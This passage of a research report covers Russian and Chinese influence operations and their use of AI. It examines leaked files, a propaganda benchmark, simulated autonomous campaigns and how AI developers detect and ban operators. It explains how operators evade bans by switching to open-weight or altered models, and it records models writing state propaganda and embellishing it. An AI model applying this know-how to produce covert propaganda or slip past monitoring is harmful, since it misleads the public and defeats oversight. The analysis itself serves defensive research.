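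A newer leak includes proposals for operations against Armenia, Ukraine, Israel and EU countries, and screenshots from a private chat server. *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, from the research newsletter gnidaproject, identifies one user as Sofiya Zakharova, an official in the Presidential Administration. After the 2024 hack, she had drawn up questions for the heads of the two companies. One was asked why he had taken notes at closed meetings, and both were asked whether they worked for foreign intelligence. This exchange is more believable than a sales pitch because it makes everyone involved look bad.

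Zakharova also exchanged messages with someone who used the name of the public relations pioneer Edward Bernays. "Bernays" sent a specification for a campaign to provoke a scandal around the Internet Governance Forum, which Russia had wanted to host but Norway hosted in June 2025. One suggested rumour was that the town had no room for all the visitors. In June, Storm-1516 spread a different story, about an environmental disaster in a river near the venue. Because the target and timing match the specification, this is good though incomplete evidence that Storm-1516 was following orders. The newsletter's researchers think "Bernays" is probably connected to the GRU, mainly because the same chats contain sabotage plans like those that other investigators have traced to GRU officers.

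The chats also contain reports on two Storm-1516 campaigns, one about a mansion that Armenia's prime minister supposedly owned in Marseille and the other about corruption in Ukraine. The reports count millions of views from 17 to 19 "counterparties". They also cover in detail how far fact-checkers' rebuttals spread, and a contractor that can present a rebuttal as proof of reach has little reason to fear exposure.

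If the newsletter's reading is right, Zakharova was receiving results from Storm-1516 while overseeing the Social Design Agency. She could tell either group to adopt the other's methods, and their campaigns might then look alike even if their staff never met. The server's user directory also included someone involved with ANO Dialog, whose network, according to Meta, shared a contractor with Doppelgänger. But the messages described so far concern targets, stories and results, and in none of them does Zakharova tell an operator to use a particular AI tool.

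Leaked staff lists also need careful reading. DomainTools, a company that studies internet infrastructure, analysed a staff directory from Reliable Recent News, one of Doppelgänger's outlets, and concluded that the names and job titles simulated a working newsroom. Anyone who believed the directory would have counted invented journalists as people who knew how to run the operation.

### Who runs Storm-1516 now, and how much it does

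Investigators disagree about whether Dougan still runs CopyCop. The EU sanctioned him in December 2025 for running a network of fake websites, and Recorded Future judged that year that he very likely ran CopyCop. The gnidaproject researchers found no clear evidence that he had operated Storm-1516's sites since the start of 2025, although they recognised his voice in one of its videos. If they are right, his method has spread to other people within the operation. The payments the Treasury described don't resolve this, because the newsletter assumes that the Treasury's phrase "U.S.-based facilitators" meant Dougan, who lives in Russia.

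Ukrainian intelligence has made the broader claim that Unit 29155 paid for the servers and the AI tools used to make the videos, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Ukrainian analysts also named a GRU officer who coordinated Storm-1516 with a group of hackers. This agrees with the American sanctions notice, but Ukraine is at war with Russia, and the agreement would be weaker evidence if both governments had relied on the same intercepted documents.

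Several organisations have counted Storm-1516's campaigns. The magazine article *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* gives the later French figure and totals from the EU's diplomatic service and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) covers campaigns against Armenia alone, with stories ranging from assassinations to marriage scandals.

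| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VIGINUM | Operations against any target | August 2023 to 5 March 2025 | 77 |
| VIGINUM | Campaigns against any target | From March 2025 | More than 150 |
| EU diplomatic service | Campaigns | 2025 | 107 |
| NewsGuard | False claims in France | January 2025 to February 2026 | 20 |
| DFRLab | Campaigns against Armenia | From spring 2025 | 45 |

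These figures overlap and rest on different definitions of a campaign, so they can't be added together. VIGINUM's two totals are the easiest to compare. They suggest that Storm-1516 became much busier, though VIGINUM also knew the operation better by then and may have missed less. The 20 false claims in France drew 194 million views, so a small number of claims can still reach a large audience. A French official told the magazine that the operators had moved from bots to paying cooperative accounts for each click, a change in distribution that AI doesn't explain.

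### GoLaxy

In September 2025, the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) published 399 pages that appeared to be internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A colleague had sent a link to the Chinese PDFs that April to Brett Goldstein, a former US government technologist at Vanderbilt University (not the Goldstein who led the 2023 forecast). According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, he pasted pieces into a language model to find out what they were.

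GoLaxy's main product was the "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro. It was supposed to collect people's posts, build psychological profiles and use AI to run personas designed for individual targets. GoLaxy publicly offered to analyse opinion, but in the files it claimed that it could change opinion on the Chinese government's behalf, according to a New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. A company trying to win government contracts has reason to exaggerate its abilities, even in private documents.

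The data collection looks better supported than the claims about personas. The files list 2,000 American public figures, including at least 117 Republican members of Congress. Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, found 170 detailed profiles of Taiwanese politicians and about 23 million household registration records, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). The number of records roughly matches Taiwan's population. The profiles recorded politicians' education, religion and residences, and Taipei Times (2026) reported that President William Lai was among those profiled. The database shows whom the company wanted to study, but it doesn't show that any persona contacted them.

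Goldstein and his colleague Brett Benson, who later published the archive in *The GoLaxy Documents*, thought the system was already in use. In an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), they wrote that GoLaxy was "already undertaking such operations". Defense One (2025) reported their view that the company had run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan. Graphika's investigators, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, disagreed about the more advanced claims. In November 2025, they accepted that the documents suggested an ambition to run sophisticated AI campaigns on a large scale, but they had "not yet observed compelling evidence of a campaign of this nature".

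Both could be partly right, since GoLaxy may have run ordinary campaigns while still testing the tailored personas. Ohlberg reports that researchers who examined the fake accounts named in the files found them at an early stage and saw no sign yet of sophisticated campaigns. Fully autonomous systems seemed to be mostly in testing, and people still did much of the work. Graphika would have trouble finding convincing personas, but that isn't evidence that they exist. Until someone matches the files to a working network of such personas, the files are best read as a plan and a sales pitch, supported by a real and very large collection of data.

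It is also unclear how closely GoLaxy answers to the state. The company denies any affiliation with a government agency, according to The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025). Goldstein saw a section about government relationships disappear from GoLaxy's website after the New York Times asked for comment. The deletion suggests the company had something to hide, but not that officials had ordered a campaign.

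The files come close to showing one operator reacting to others. GoLaxy presented GoPro as an answer to information operations led by the West, so it at least expected Chinese officials to worry about falling behind. But naming Western operations in a pitch does not show that GoLaxy had studied how they work. The Record describes China as moving "from imitation to innovation", but it gives no evidence that Chinese operators had copied Russia's methods.

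Ohlberg's account of China's domestic market helps explain why Chinese contractors resemble one another. In 2016 a central directive made government bodies at every level responsible for responding quickly to public anger online. Courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices began buying monitoring services, and many competing firms built similar products for them. One system, called "Army Dog", lets an administrator assign tasks and talking points to human commenters and track their work. Some firms have since added DeepSeek's models, which may make up for a shortage of staff who write foreign languages well. The contractors sell to the same kinds of client and can build on the same open-weight models. Some surely copy competitors too, as firms in crowded markets do, but the procurement records don't show where a product's design came from.

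### The shrinking American record

The US government has since closed or shrunk several units that tracked foreign influence. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In April the State Department closed the office that had succeeded its Global Engagement Center, which used to expose foreign propaganda. In August the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that other parts of her office would absorb the core work of the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Officials argued that such units had interfered with Americans' speech or duplicated other agencies' work.

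Prosecutors can still seek warrants and the Treasury can still impose sanctions, but fewer people now work on assembling these cases. If American disclosures become rarer, that will be weak evidence that foreign operators have become less active.

Jessica Brandt, a former director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that AI companies should publish threat reports as routinely as social media companies have. She argued that the reports would create a public record and give journalists and researchers leads to follow. Such reports would help, but AI companies can't demand a think tank's bank statements or find out who pays for a server. Payment records and seized equipment matter most as evidence when operators run open-weight models privately.

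European agencies can fill part of the gap, and VIGINUM, the French agency, publishes more checkable detail than the Treasury did. But it looks mainly for threats to French and European debate, so it is less likely to notice a campaign aimed at voters in Ohio or Bolivia. Its investigators also rely largely on publicly available evidence, whereas the Meliorator case depended on an American warrant to search accounts held by an American company.

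## Tests of what a language model gives an operator

An AI technique will spread further if it saves operators a lot of work, and bans will do less to stop it if operators can easily switch to another model. Sanctions notices and leaked files show who paid for an operator's tools but seldom measure what the tools achieved. Researchers have tried to measure those effects on a real propaganda site and in laboratory tests.

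### A Russian-linked site before and after AI

The best evidence of what an operator gains comes from DC Weekly, a sham American news site run by a Russian operation. *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the site's articles from before and after 20 September 2023, when its operators adopted a language model. Before then, they copied stories word for word, mostly from RT and the American site The Gateway Pundit, and sometimes replaced the source's name with their own. Afterwards, the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures often matched stories that other outlets, mainly Fox News and Russian state media, had published the same day. One of the first new articles carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

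The researchers downloaded the site's posts before anyone had publicly exposed it, so the operators were not yet reacting to publicity. They analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier months before. It had slowed down in the two months just before the switch, and the researchers mostly left those months out of the comparison to avoid exaggerating the gain.

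The researchers could not rule out that other changes inside the operation raised output. Faster writing is unlikely to explain much of the increase, because copying a story already took almost no time. It is more likely that the model let the operators use more sources. A copied story is useful only if the original already has the right slant, but a model can add the slant or translate the story from Russian. The articles contain notes from the model showing that the operators wanted a cynical tone about NATO and the US government. They also had the model score incoming stories for importance, presumably to choose which ones to rewrite.

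The evidence that the site covered more subjects is weaker. The researchers measured entropy, which rises as text is spread more evenly over different topics, and found that it rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But they averaged the scores of individual articles. A site where every article covered a single, different subject would score zero, so the rise shows only that individual articles mixed more topics. The longer list of sources is better evidence of a wider range.

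To find out whether quality had suffered, the researchers surveyed 880 Americans, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' arguments, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive. The difference was not statistically significant, though a test with so few articles could miss a small loss of persuasiveness. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) had already found that GPT-3 could write persuasive propaganda. When a person edited the prompts or picked the best results, GPT-3's articles were sometimes as persuasive as the foreign propagandists' own.

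Operators could fill a website cheaply even without a model. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Internet Research Agency employed 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height in 2016. DC Weekly averaged about 650 articles a week over the eight months, and for most of that time it only copied articles. The agency's staff did harder work, such as running personas and making memes, so the comparison shows more about how cheap it is to publish in volume than about AI.

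### The same instructions on another model

After DC Weekly was exposed, the campaign quickly opened similar sites in the CopyCop network. Recorded Future judged that the network later switched from OpenAI's models to altered versions of Llama 3. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) tested that judgement on 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's sites.

To test whether a network had used Llama 3 to produce its articles, researchers had seven open-weight models rewrite them, along with ordinary French press articles, and measured how much of the text changed. Language models tend to alter AI-written text less than human writing, so if Llama 3 had produced the network's articles, Llama 3 models should change them less than the press articles. All three Llama 3 models did, but so did a Mistral model and another built on Mistral, and the difference was largest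 for Mistral. The network may have used both families, or the test may be unable to distinguish them. Either way, an outsider can't reliably track an operator from one model to the next by examining the operator's prose.

Instructions left in the articles are more informative. One French article contained a ten-point checklist that included removing references to other media, condemning Presidents Macron and Zelensky, and describing Putin positively. Notes left in DC Weekly articles in 2023 had described much the same task with American targets, favouring Trump and the Republicans over Biden and the Democrats. By the time of the French article, the campaign had switched models but kept the same method.

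Icard and colleagues found traces of prompts or other model errors on 50 of the 84 French sites, though they used a language model to find them and did not check its accuracy against human readers. Nobody has a comparable count from when the campaign used OpenAI's models, so it is unclear whether switching away from them made the errors more common.

### Which models will repeat a state's claims

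InfoOps Bench measures how readily different models write posts that promote state propaganda. Each week, Quelle and colleagues' system collects about a million articles and posts from outlets and official accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. It extracts the allegations in them, discards repeats and has a language model estimate how harmful each allegation would be if false and widely believed. The benchmark uses a sample of 50 harmful allegations and excludes from its scores any that an automated fact-check has found to be true.

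Each model receives each claim in four framings. The simplest is a request for a social media post, while the most elaborate casts the model as a news influencer or an advocacy campaign. None mentions propaganda or where the claim came from. A second model classifies each answer as making the claim more harmful, repeating it as given, or removing most of the harm. The first two outcomes count as compliance, and a model's integrity score is the percentage of its answers that did not comply. The second model's labels matched human labels 92.3% of the time on compliance and 84.6% on the exact category.

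In July 2026, 17 models from 8 providers had integrity scores from 9.3% to 91.0%. The table gives compliance rates for eight of these models, so a model's integrity score is 100 minus the figure in the second column. The last two columns come from control tests with other kinds of political claims.

| Model | Complied with state claims (%) | Repeated them as given (%) | Made them more harmful (%) | Complied with uncontroversial claims (%) | Complied with claims critical of China (%) |
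| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 1.1 | 70 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13.2 | 12.8 | 0.5 | 70 | 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 25.3 | 24.5 | 0.7 | 88 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 44.5 | 0.0 | 95 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.6 | 62.4 | 4.2 | 96 | 18 |
| GLM 5.2 | 75.6 | 69.5 | 6.1 | 99 | 92 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.3 | 68.8 | 9.5 | 97 | 97 |
| Ministral 14B | 90.7 | 28.5 | 62.2 | 96 | 98 |

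A model can score well by avoiding politics in general. The researchers checked for this with 50 uncontroversial claims, for example that NATO had admitted Finland and Sweden. Haiku, which had the highest integrity score, complied for only 70% of them, because it added advice about journalism ethics that the judge counted as weakening the claim.

Another 50 claims were well-founded criticisms of China, for example that its military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Compliance fell sharply for DeepSeek's models and for Kimi K3, whose provider blocked 55 of 200 such prompts with a filter. It hardly changed for GLM 5.2, which is also Chinese. Political censorship therefore probably explains part of Kimi's and DeepSeek's resistance in the main test, and it would hinder a critic of Beijing far more than an operator working for it.

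The judge's errors could easily change the order of models with similar scores, but they can't account for a gap of almost 82 points. All the prompts were in English, and Quelle and colleagues expect models to comply more often in other languages. Compliance is also not always a fault. Both Russian outlets and some sincere voters argue that supporting Ukraine is futile, and a request for a post with no other context doesn't show which of them sent it.

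### When an operator can choose the model

The 17 models complied 56% of the time on average, but an operator who can choose among them can use the most compliant, Ministral 14B, which wrote usable posts 90.7% of the time. If Anthropic had cut Haiku's rate from 9% to zero, the average would have fallen by about half a point, but this operator would not have been affected. Making Ministral 14B stricter would hardly help either, because the operator could switch to one of two smaller Ministral models that complied about 88% of the time. Mistral has also released these models' files, so people who have already downloaded them can keep using the old versions.

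An operator can also keep asking a strict model after it refuses. If every request had the same independent chance of success, a usable post would take an average of about 11 requests to Haiku and 1.1 to Ministral 14B. However, refusals probably cluster around certain claims, so requests for some claims would never succeed. Eleven automated requests cost little, but the developer of a hosted model can see from the ten failures what somebody is trying to do.

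The most compliant model may not be the most useful one, because an operator with approved talking points may not want inventions that contradict the rest of the campaign. Ministral 14B added harmful details in 62.2% of its answers, and the 8B version embellished one claim with a line about "turning deadly pathogens into weapons". GLM 5.2 and Gemma 4 31B, both open-weight, repeated claims as given more than twice as often as Ministral 14B. The judge was less reliable at distinguishing repeated claims from embellished ones, but the difference is about 40 points.

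Operators did not need elaborate prompts to get these results, since the plain request for a post produced the most compliance overall. Yet many still use hosted models that sometimes refuse. They may prefer the writing or find the service convenient, and much of what they ask for, such as translations and status reports, looks harmless. The range of scores shows that an operator could easily move to a model that refuses less, but it doesn't measure how often operators do so.

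### Personas on small local models

Keeping up a persona is harder than writing one post. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) tested four small models that run on a user's own machine. Three were open-weight models with 24 to 30 billion parameters (the numerical settings a model learns in training). The fourth was Gemini Nano, which Google builds into its Chrome browser. Each model played eight personas with a set ideology, style and tone, such as far right, aggressive and sarcastic. As each persona, the model replied to 180 posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. It then replied to the comment that each poster had picked as the most convincing.

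The models produced 11,520 replies and never refused. One of them, Qwen3, also graded how well each reply fitted its persona on a scale from 1 to 5. The four models' average grades differed little, ranging from about 3.9 to 4.4. The persona mattered more than the model. When Qwen3 could see the thread being answered, its grades for one empathetic moderate rose by up to 0.47, while those for a sarcastic right-winger fell by up to 0.59.

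An operator with good persona descriptions could therefore probably change models without much loss. The descriptions are short texts that anyone can pass on, like the prompts and manuals that Anthropic found. But the conclusion about changing models rests on marks from a single AI judge, Qwen3. It does not seem to have favoured its own replies, which got the lowest marks, but no person read any of the replies, and one that suits an "aggressive" persona may still look machine-written. The models never refused, but this does not contradict InfoOps Bench, because they only had to argue about ordinary forum topics, not promote false claims from state media.

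Olejnik also found that the far-left and far-right personas became more extreme when they answered a counter-argument. The share of their replies that the judge rated extreme rose from 42–64%, depending on the model, to 69–85%. Olejnik suggests investigators look for accounts whose views and manner stay unusually constant across conversations. That might work, but the study did not compare the personas with real people, many of whom are also very consistent online.

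### A simulated campaign

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a whole campaign on an imitation social network with 10,000 simulated civilians, 1,000 AI-run operator accounts and a hidden AI manager that guided the operators. The main runs used the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B. The campaign went through ten phases, from studying the population to spreading stories and revising the plan. The researchers set the goals and rules, and the software chose the individual actions.

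The study ran each campaign 13 times and compared each run with a matched run that had no operators. On a scale from 0 to 10, one campaign raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132 points. Another lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336 points.

These changes depend heavily on a formula the researchers wrote. When a civilian saw a relevant post, a model rated its persuasiveness. The software multiplied that rating by the civilian's trust in the source, a discount for repetition and several other factors, then moved the civilian's score by the result. Once the operators had shown civilians enough relevant posts, the scores were almost bound to move, and different multipliers would have changed the size of the effect from the same posts. The operators also had unusually favourable conditions. They made up one account in eleven, about half the civilians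 interacted with one of them, and the researchers left tests of moderation for later work. The paper states that it does not estimate persuasion in the real world.

The simulation shows that one open-weight model can perform every job in a campaign without a person approving each step. In a blog post, *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, Olejnik adds that runs with Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.2 showed that the system works across model families. The paper makes the more limited claim that the software ran on other models, but that the stories they produced could vary and the operators might behave differently.

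The model was easier to replace than the rest of the system. The blog post describes months of designing, running and analysing campaigns, and the main runs used Nvidia H200 processors, which are made for data centres. Few operators are likely to build such a system themselves, but more could use one that somebody sold or published.

### Persuading readers and finding them

Quelle and colleagues cite experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in which further training and better prompts made models over 50% more persuasive. According to Olejnik, a specially trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters was also tested in the same experiments, and it matched or beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o in several settings. An operator who moved to a small open-weight model might therefore lose little persuasive power. The operator would still have to get people to read the messages, which most persuasion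 experiments don't test because they pay participants to read them.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) examines both whether a chatbot can persuade people and whether people will talk to it. In experiments with over 10,000 participants, a conversation with a Claude model changed opinions about as much as a video of a person making the case. The researchers then advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for a conversation. Fewer than 1% of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

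The study estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 for each voter persuaded, against $100 for video advertisements. This assumes that a chatbot would work as well in real life as in the experiment, while an advertisement would keep only 1% of its effect, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts surveyed. The median estimate was 14%, which would bring the cost of advertisements down to about $7, far cheaper than chatbots. The Claude models in the study are now old, and newer ones may argue better, but they still wouldn't persuade people who never open the chat.

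Covert operators partly avoid this problem because they can reply under popular posts and don't need anyone to start a conversation. But they depend on the reach of those posts and of their own accounts, which varied widely among Rybar's seven tweets and was mostly poor in the operations Graphika reviewed. An operator who adopts another operator's model and prompts still has to build, borrow or buy an audience.

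## What the spread means for monitoring the misuse of AI models

Monitoring lets developers find and ban operators who misuse their models, but a ban does limited damage because the operator can usually switch to another model. Monitoring may matter more for tracing where a technique came from, because developers can see operators' plans and drafts, which are the records most likely to reveal it. Banning an operator can get in the way of this tracing, since the developer can no longer see what the operator does.

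### How a developer finds an operator

Monitoring starts with software, since no company could have people read every conversation. Anthropic trains its systems to recognise signs that somebody is planning a campaign, choosing its targets or writing its material. Investigators then examine the suspicious accounts, look for others that the same people run, and search public posts for places where the material appeared. If they conclude that an account belongs to an influence operation, Anthropic bans it and builds new automated checks based on the operator's habits. It also gives other companies, and sometimes the authorities, indicators they can search for, such as web domains and account names.

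Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations in its September report through its own detection and investigations. All Eyes on Wagner, the group that traced Politology's chatbot invoices, tipped Anthropic off about the media coordinator in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI tipped it off about the Kenyan marketer.

A flag from monitoring software is poor evidence by itself. In an invented example, 10 million people write about politics on a service, and 1,000 of them work for influence operations. The software flags 90% of the operators and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users. It therefore flags 900 operators and about 10,000 innocent people, so only 8% of its flags are right. Investigators then keep only the flagged accounts that share some unusual trait with another flagged account, which is true of half of the flagged operators but 1% of the flagged innocent people.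 That leaves 450 operators and about 100 innocent people, so 82% of the remaining flags are right, but the investigators miss the other 550 operators.

OpenAI said in October 2025 that it looks at "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions", and the Kenyan case shows why. Any one of the marketer's tweets about electricity prices could have been a sincere opinion, but the marketer asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 and told it to make them look spontaneous. Asking a model to rewrite a news story for conservative readers is also unremarkable on its own, but Anthropic could see a single account at LKM, the French advertising agency, slanting the same stories in opposite directions.

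Behaviour can also connect accounts that share no infrastructure, as the common playbook did in the MEK case.

A user's behaviour seldom proves deception, because an honest campaign office might also ask a model for 50 short posts. Investigators usually have to find out who posted the text, and under what name, before they can tell an influence operation from ordinary political marketing.

### Where banned operators go

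When a displaced operator moves to another hosted model, a second developer has a chance to notice the misuse, as Anthropic did with the Kenyan marketer, but no developer has that chance if the operator moves to an open-weight model.

Operators may use a second model even when the first hasn't refused them. The Bangladeshi operator had Claude write 1,500 image prompts, which Anthropic thinks probably went to other companies' models because Claude could not make images. OpenAI also found operators using different models at different points in their work, so a company that discovers a second model in an operation can't assume that its own refusals drove the operator there.

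Bans probably also change which operators AI companies can see. Those with engineers and their own computers can most easily leave hosted services, while a lone marketer is more likely to open another account. If so, the companies' reports will increasingly describe less capable operators, and a fall in reported cases could mean that the more capable ones have left.

One response would be to watch operators for a while before banning them. OpenAI would not have learned that the campaign against Takaichi had gone ahead if it had closed the user's account after the refusal. A short delay seems defensible when the user is only editing status reports, but it would be much harder to justify in the MEK case, where Claude was impersonating a real activist in conversations with people inside Iran.

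AI companies could better measure whether the operators they ban continue by other means. When investigators ban an operator, they often know some of the public accounts that posted its material. They could count those accounts' posts for two months before and after the ban and publish the result. If the posting stopped, the ban probably disrupted the operation, but if it continued at the same rate, the operator had most likely found another model or gone back to writing by hand.

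*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) warned the US Congress about distillation, another route to unmonitored models. A developer can train a model on a stronger model's output and acquire its abilities without its safeguards. If the developer then releases the new model openly, anyone can misuse it. Meserole was discussing cyberattacks, where stronger models give attackers abilities they lacked. The argument applies less to influence operations, because small open-weight models can already write comments and keep up a persona.

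### One operation, several partial views

One company may see only a small part of an operation, as the Burke Institute case shows. Besides the promotional posts, OpenAI saw its users make logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, but it didn't see anyone write the institute's articles. Meta had the records of the institute's Facebook Pages, and Telegram presumably knew more about who managed the channels. OpenAI connected its users to the institute because their posts linked to the institute's website. If the operators had used ChatGPT only for the logos, OpenAI's investigators might never have looked at the institute.

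Published cases are also hard to add up. *Toward interoperable representation and sharing of disinformation incidents in cyber threat intelligence* (Sánchez González, Pastor-Galindo and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2025) lists several public collections. EUvsDisinfo holds more than 18,200 reports, Disinfodex 379 campaigns, a DFRLab tracker 86 entries and the Media Manipulation Casebook 36. These collections count different things, so the totals are weak evidence of how many operations exist.

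AI companies mostly report which operations used a technique without saying how many operations they checked, so readers can't work out how common the technique is. OpenAI has acknowledged a similar problem with fraud, where its evidence is too fragmentary to compare scams reliably.

### A common vocabulary

Sharing indicators is the simplest remedy. Anthropic published a sample of LKM's sites and the identifier that tied them to one account, and offered the full list separately. Other companies can search for these sites and the identifier immediately. But indicators go out of date because operators can replace domains and accounts, and each indicator identifies a particular operation rather than a technique.

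DISARM, a catalogue of disinformation techniques, is meant to fill that gap. It gives each technique a code and groups the techniques under four phases: plan, prepare, execute and assess. STIX is a standard format that security companies use to exchange records of cyberattacks. Sánchez González and colleagues worked out how to write DISARM records in STIX and built DISINFOX, an open-source platform for storing and sharing them. The EU and the United States had already agreed on DISARM and STIX for exchanging information about foreign manipulation.

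Their worked example is a false story from 2022, which claimed that Ukraine had sold French howitzers on the black market. The record names Russia as the actor and France as a target, and lists ten techniques. It would help an analyst find similar stories, but it could easily mislead someone looking for copying:

- The actor is simply "Russia". If a method passed from the Social Design Agency to a GRU contractor, records like this would show the same actor using it twice.
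- One observation, that supposed experts said Russia had replicated the howitzers, produces two codes, "create fake research" and "use fake experts". Anyone who counted the codes that two incidents share would count this likeness twice.
- The code for fake experts would cover both the Burke Institute, which borrowed real professors' names, and No Bell, which invented Dr Godsin. The difference between the two methods would disappear.

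The form for adding a case has the same weakness. According to *DISINFOX* (Sánchez González, Pastor Galindo and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2025), it asks for a name, description, date, target countries, actors and techniques, but has no separate field for the AI model, the contractor or the evidence behind the attribution. When the researchers displayed a case in OpenCTI, a program for analysing such records, the infrastructure part of the diagram was empty.

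These gaps are fixable, since STIX already has record types for tools and infrastructure, and Sánchez González and colleagues describe their own version as minimal. A bigger obstacle is that analysts have to label each incident by hand, and the collection had only 118. The researchers suggest that language models could do some of the labelling, but someone would then have to check whether different models assign the same codes.

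### Joint channels

AI companies already tip each other off one-to-one, as Meta did with No Bell. The main joint channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, from May 2026, calls its scope "deliberately narrow". Members may share flaws in models, threats of unauthorised access or manipulation, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The examples include biological weapons and cyberattacks but not influence operations.

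The agreement would still cover some influence cases. If a propagandist found a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, members could share information about that flaw. It is much less clear that the agreement covers a paying customer who asks for 50 inoffensive tweets. Anthropic doesn't say whether OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan marketer went through the Forum.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* found it unclear how the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement was being implemented. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 gives more detail. It mentions members sharing security vulnerabilities and collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, but gives no figures. Members may use shared information to profile threat actors, so they could probably also share indicators of influence operations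 under the agreement if they widened the categories of information it covers.

The Forum can reasonably argue for sharing a narrow range of information, because companies are more likely to keep participating if what they receive is useful, and lists of thousands of throwaway accounts would bury the important warnings. A small additional category for influence operations, limited to confirmed cases and reusable material such as prompts and templates, would mostly avoid this. Membership is a harder problem, because operators have used or tried some models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, which are not members. The Forum plans to pilot sharing with other leading AI companies, but no company can report on a model that someone else is running privately.

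Competition law also discourages sharing. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that AI companies have been cautious because sharing information about users or business details could expose them to antitrust action. FDD was writing mainly about distillation, but sharing lists of banned customers raises a similar question. Meserole, who directs the Forum, asked Congress for clearer guidance and argued for strengthening existing channels over creating new ones. Others have proposed new channels, including a sharing centre under the Department of Homeland Security in the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan and an industry alliance's "Shared AI Findings Exchange" (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

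Sharing indicators also makes mistakes more harmful. If six companies automatically block everyone on a common list, one company's error shuts an innocent person out of six services. A company that receives an indicator from another should therefore investigate the account before deciding whether to block it.

### Regular reports and outside access

A legal duty to report could produce more consistent information than voluntary case studies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and compares choices such as who receives reports, whether reporters stay anonymous and whether near misses count. The Frontier Model Forum warns that vague duties lead to many inconsistent reports, and that short deadlines force companies to report before they understand what happened. It also expects companies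 to share less with one another if sharing can trigger a duty to report. The Forum represents companies that would have to comply, but its point about deadlines applies well to influence operations, because finding out who is behind them can take months.

A report every six months with fixed fields would suit this subject better than a reporting deadline for each incident. OpenAI's Burke Institute report comes close to a usable format, with separate headings for the actor, the AI activity, the non-AI activity and the impact. If every company used those headings and added the number of operations it had checked for each technique, readers could at least compare one period with the next.

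Outside researchers could check the companies' conclusions if they had access to the evidence. Meta already lets vetted researchers study removed posts, but most of those posts had been public, and prompts are more sensitive. The MEK users' prompts, for example, included private conversations with people in Iran, who could be in danger if the prompts leaked. Instead of reading conversations, researchers might send a company a prompt or template and ask how many banned operations had used it. They would have to trust the company's search, so an independent auditor should sometimes repeat it.

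### Provenance marks and release tests

Provenance marks record how a piece of media was made. Some are signed data attached to a file, while others are software-detectable patterns in the image, sound or text itself. A mark that identified the generator would be very useful for studying how techniques spread. If it showed that two unconnected operators had used the same product, as Synthesia's customers did, investigators would have an early reason to suspect that each had adopted the technique independently.

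Ordinary copying can strip the attached data that marks a file as AI-generated, and short comments contain too little text to hold a reliable watermark. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also choose not to mark its output. A missing mark is therefore no evidence that a person made something. Many Indian campaigners used AI openly, so a mark doesn't show deception either. Marks would help most with images and video from commercial services, so they would cover Wolf News but not CopyCop's articles.

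Developers could also test open-weight models before release, when they can still change or withhold them. InfoOps Bench is one possible test. But a good score applies only to the model as released, and operators can use altered versions, as CopyCop very likely did. A pass mark could also encourage developers to make models avoid politics altogether, which would hinder honest users more than operators who can switch to other models.

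A more useful test would include altered versions of the new model and measure what it adds to the models already available for download. It will often add very little for propaganda articles in English. It might add a lot if it wrote convincingly in a language that existing open-weight models handle badly, or ran hundreds of personas without supervision. The developer would then have a reason to delay release or warn social media companies, though a delay could also deprive everyone else who speaks that language of a good translator.

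### Privacy and wrongful bans

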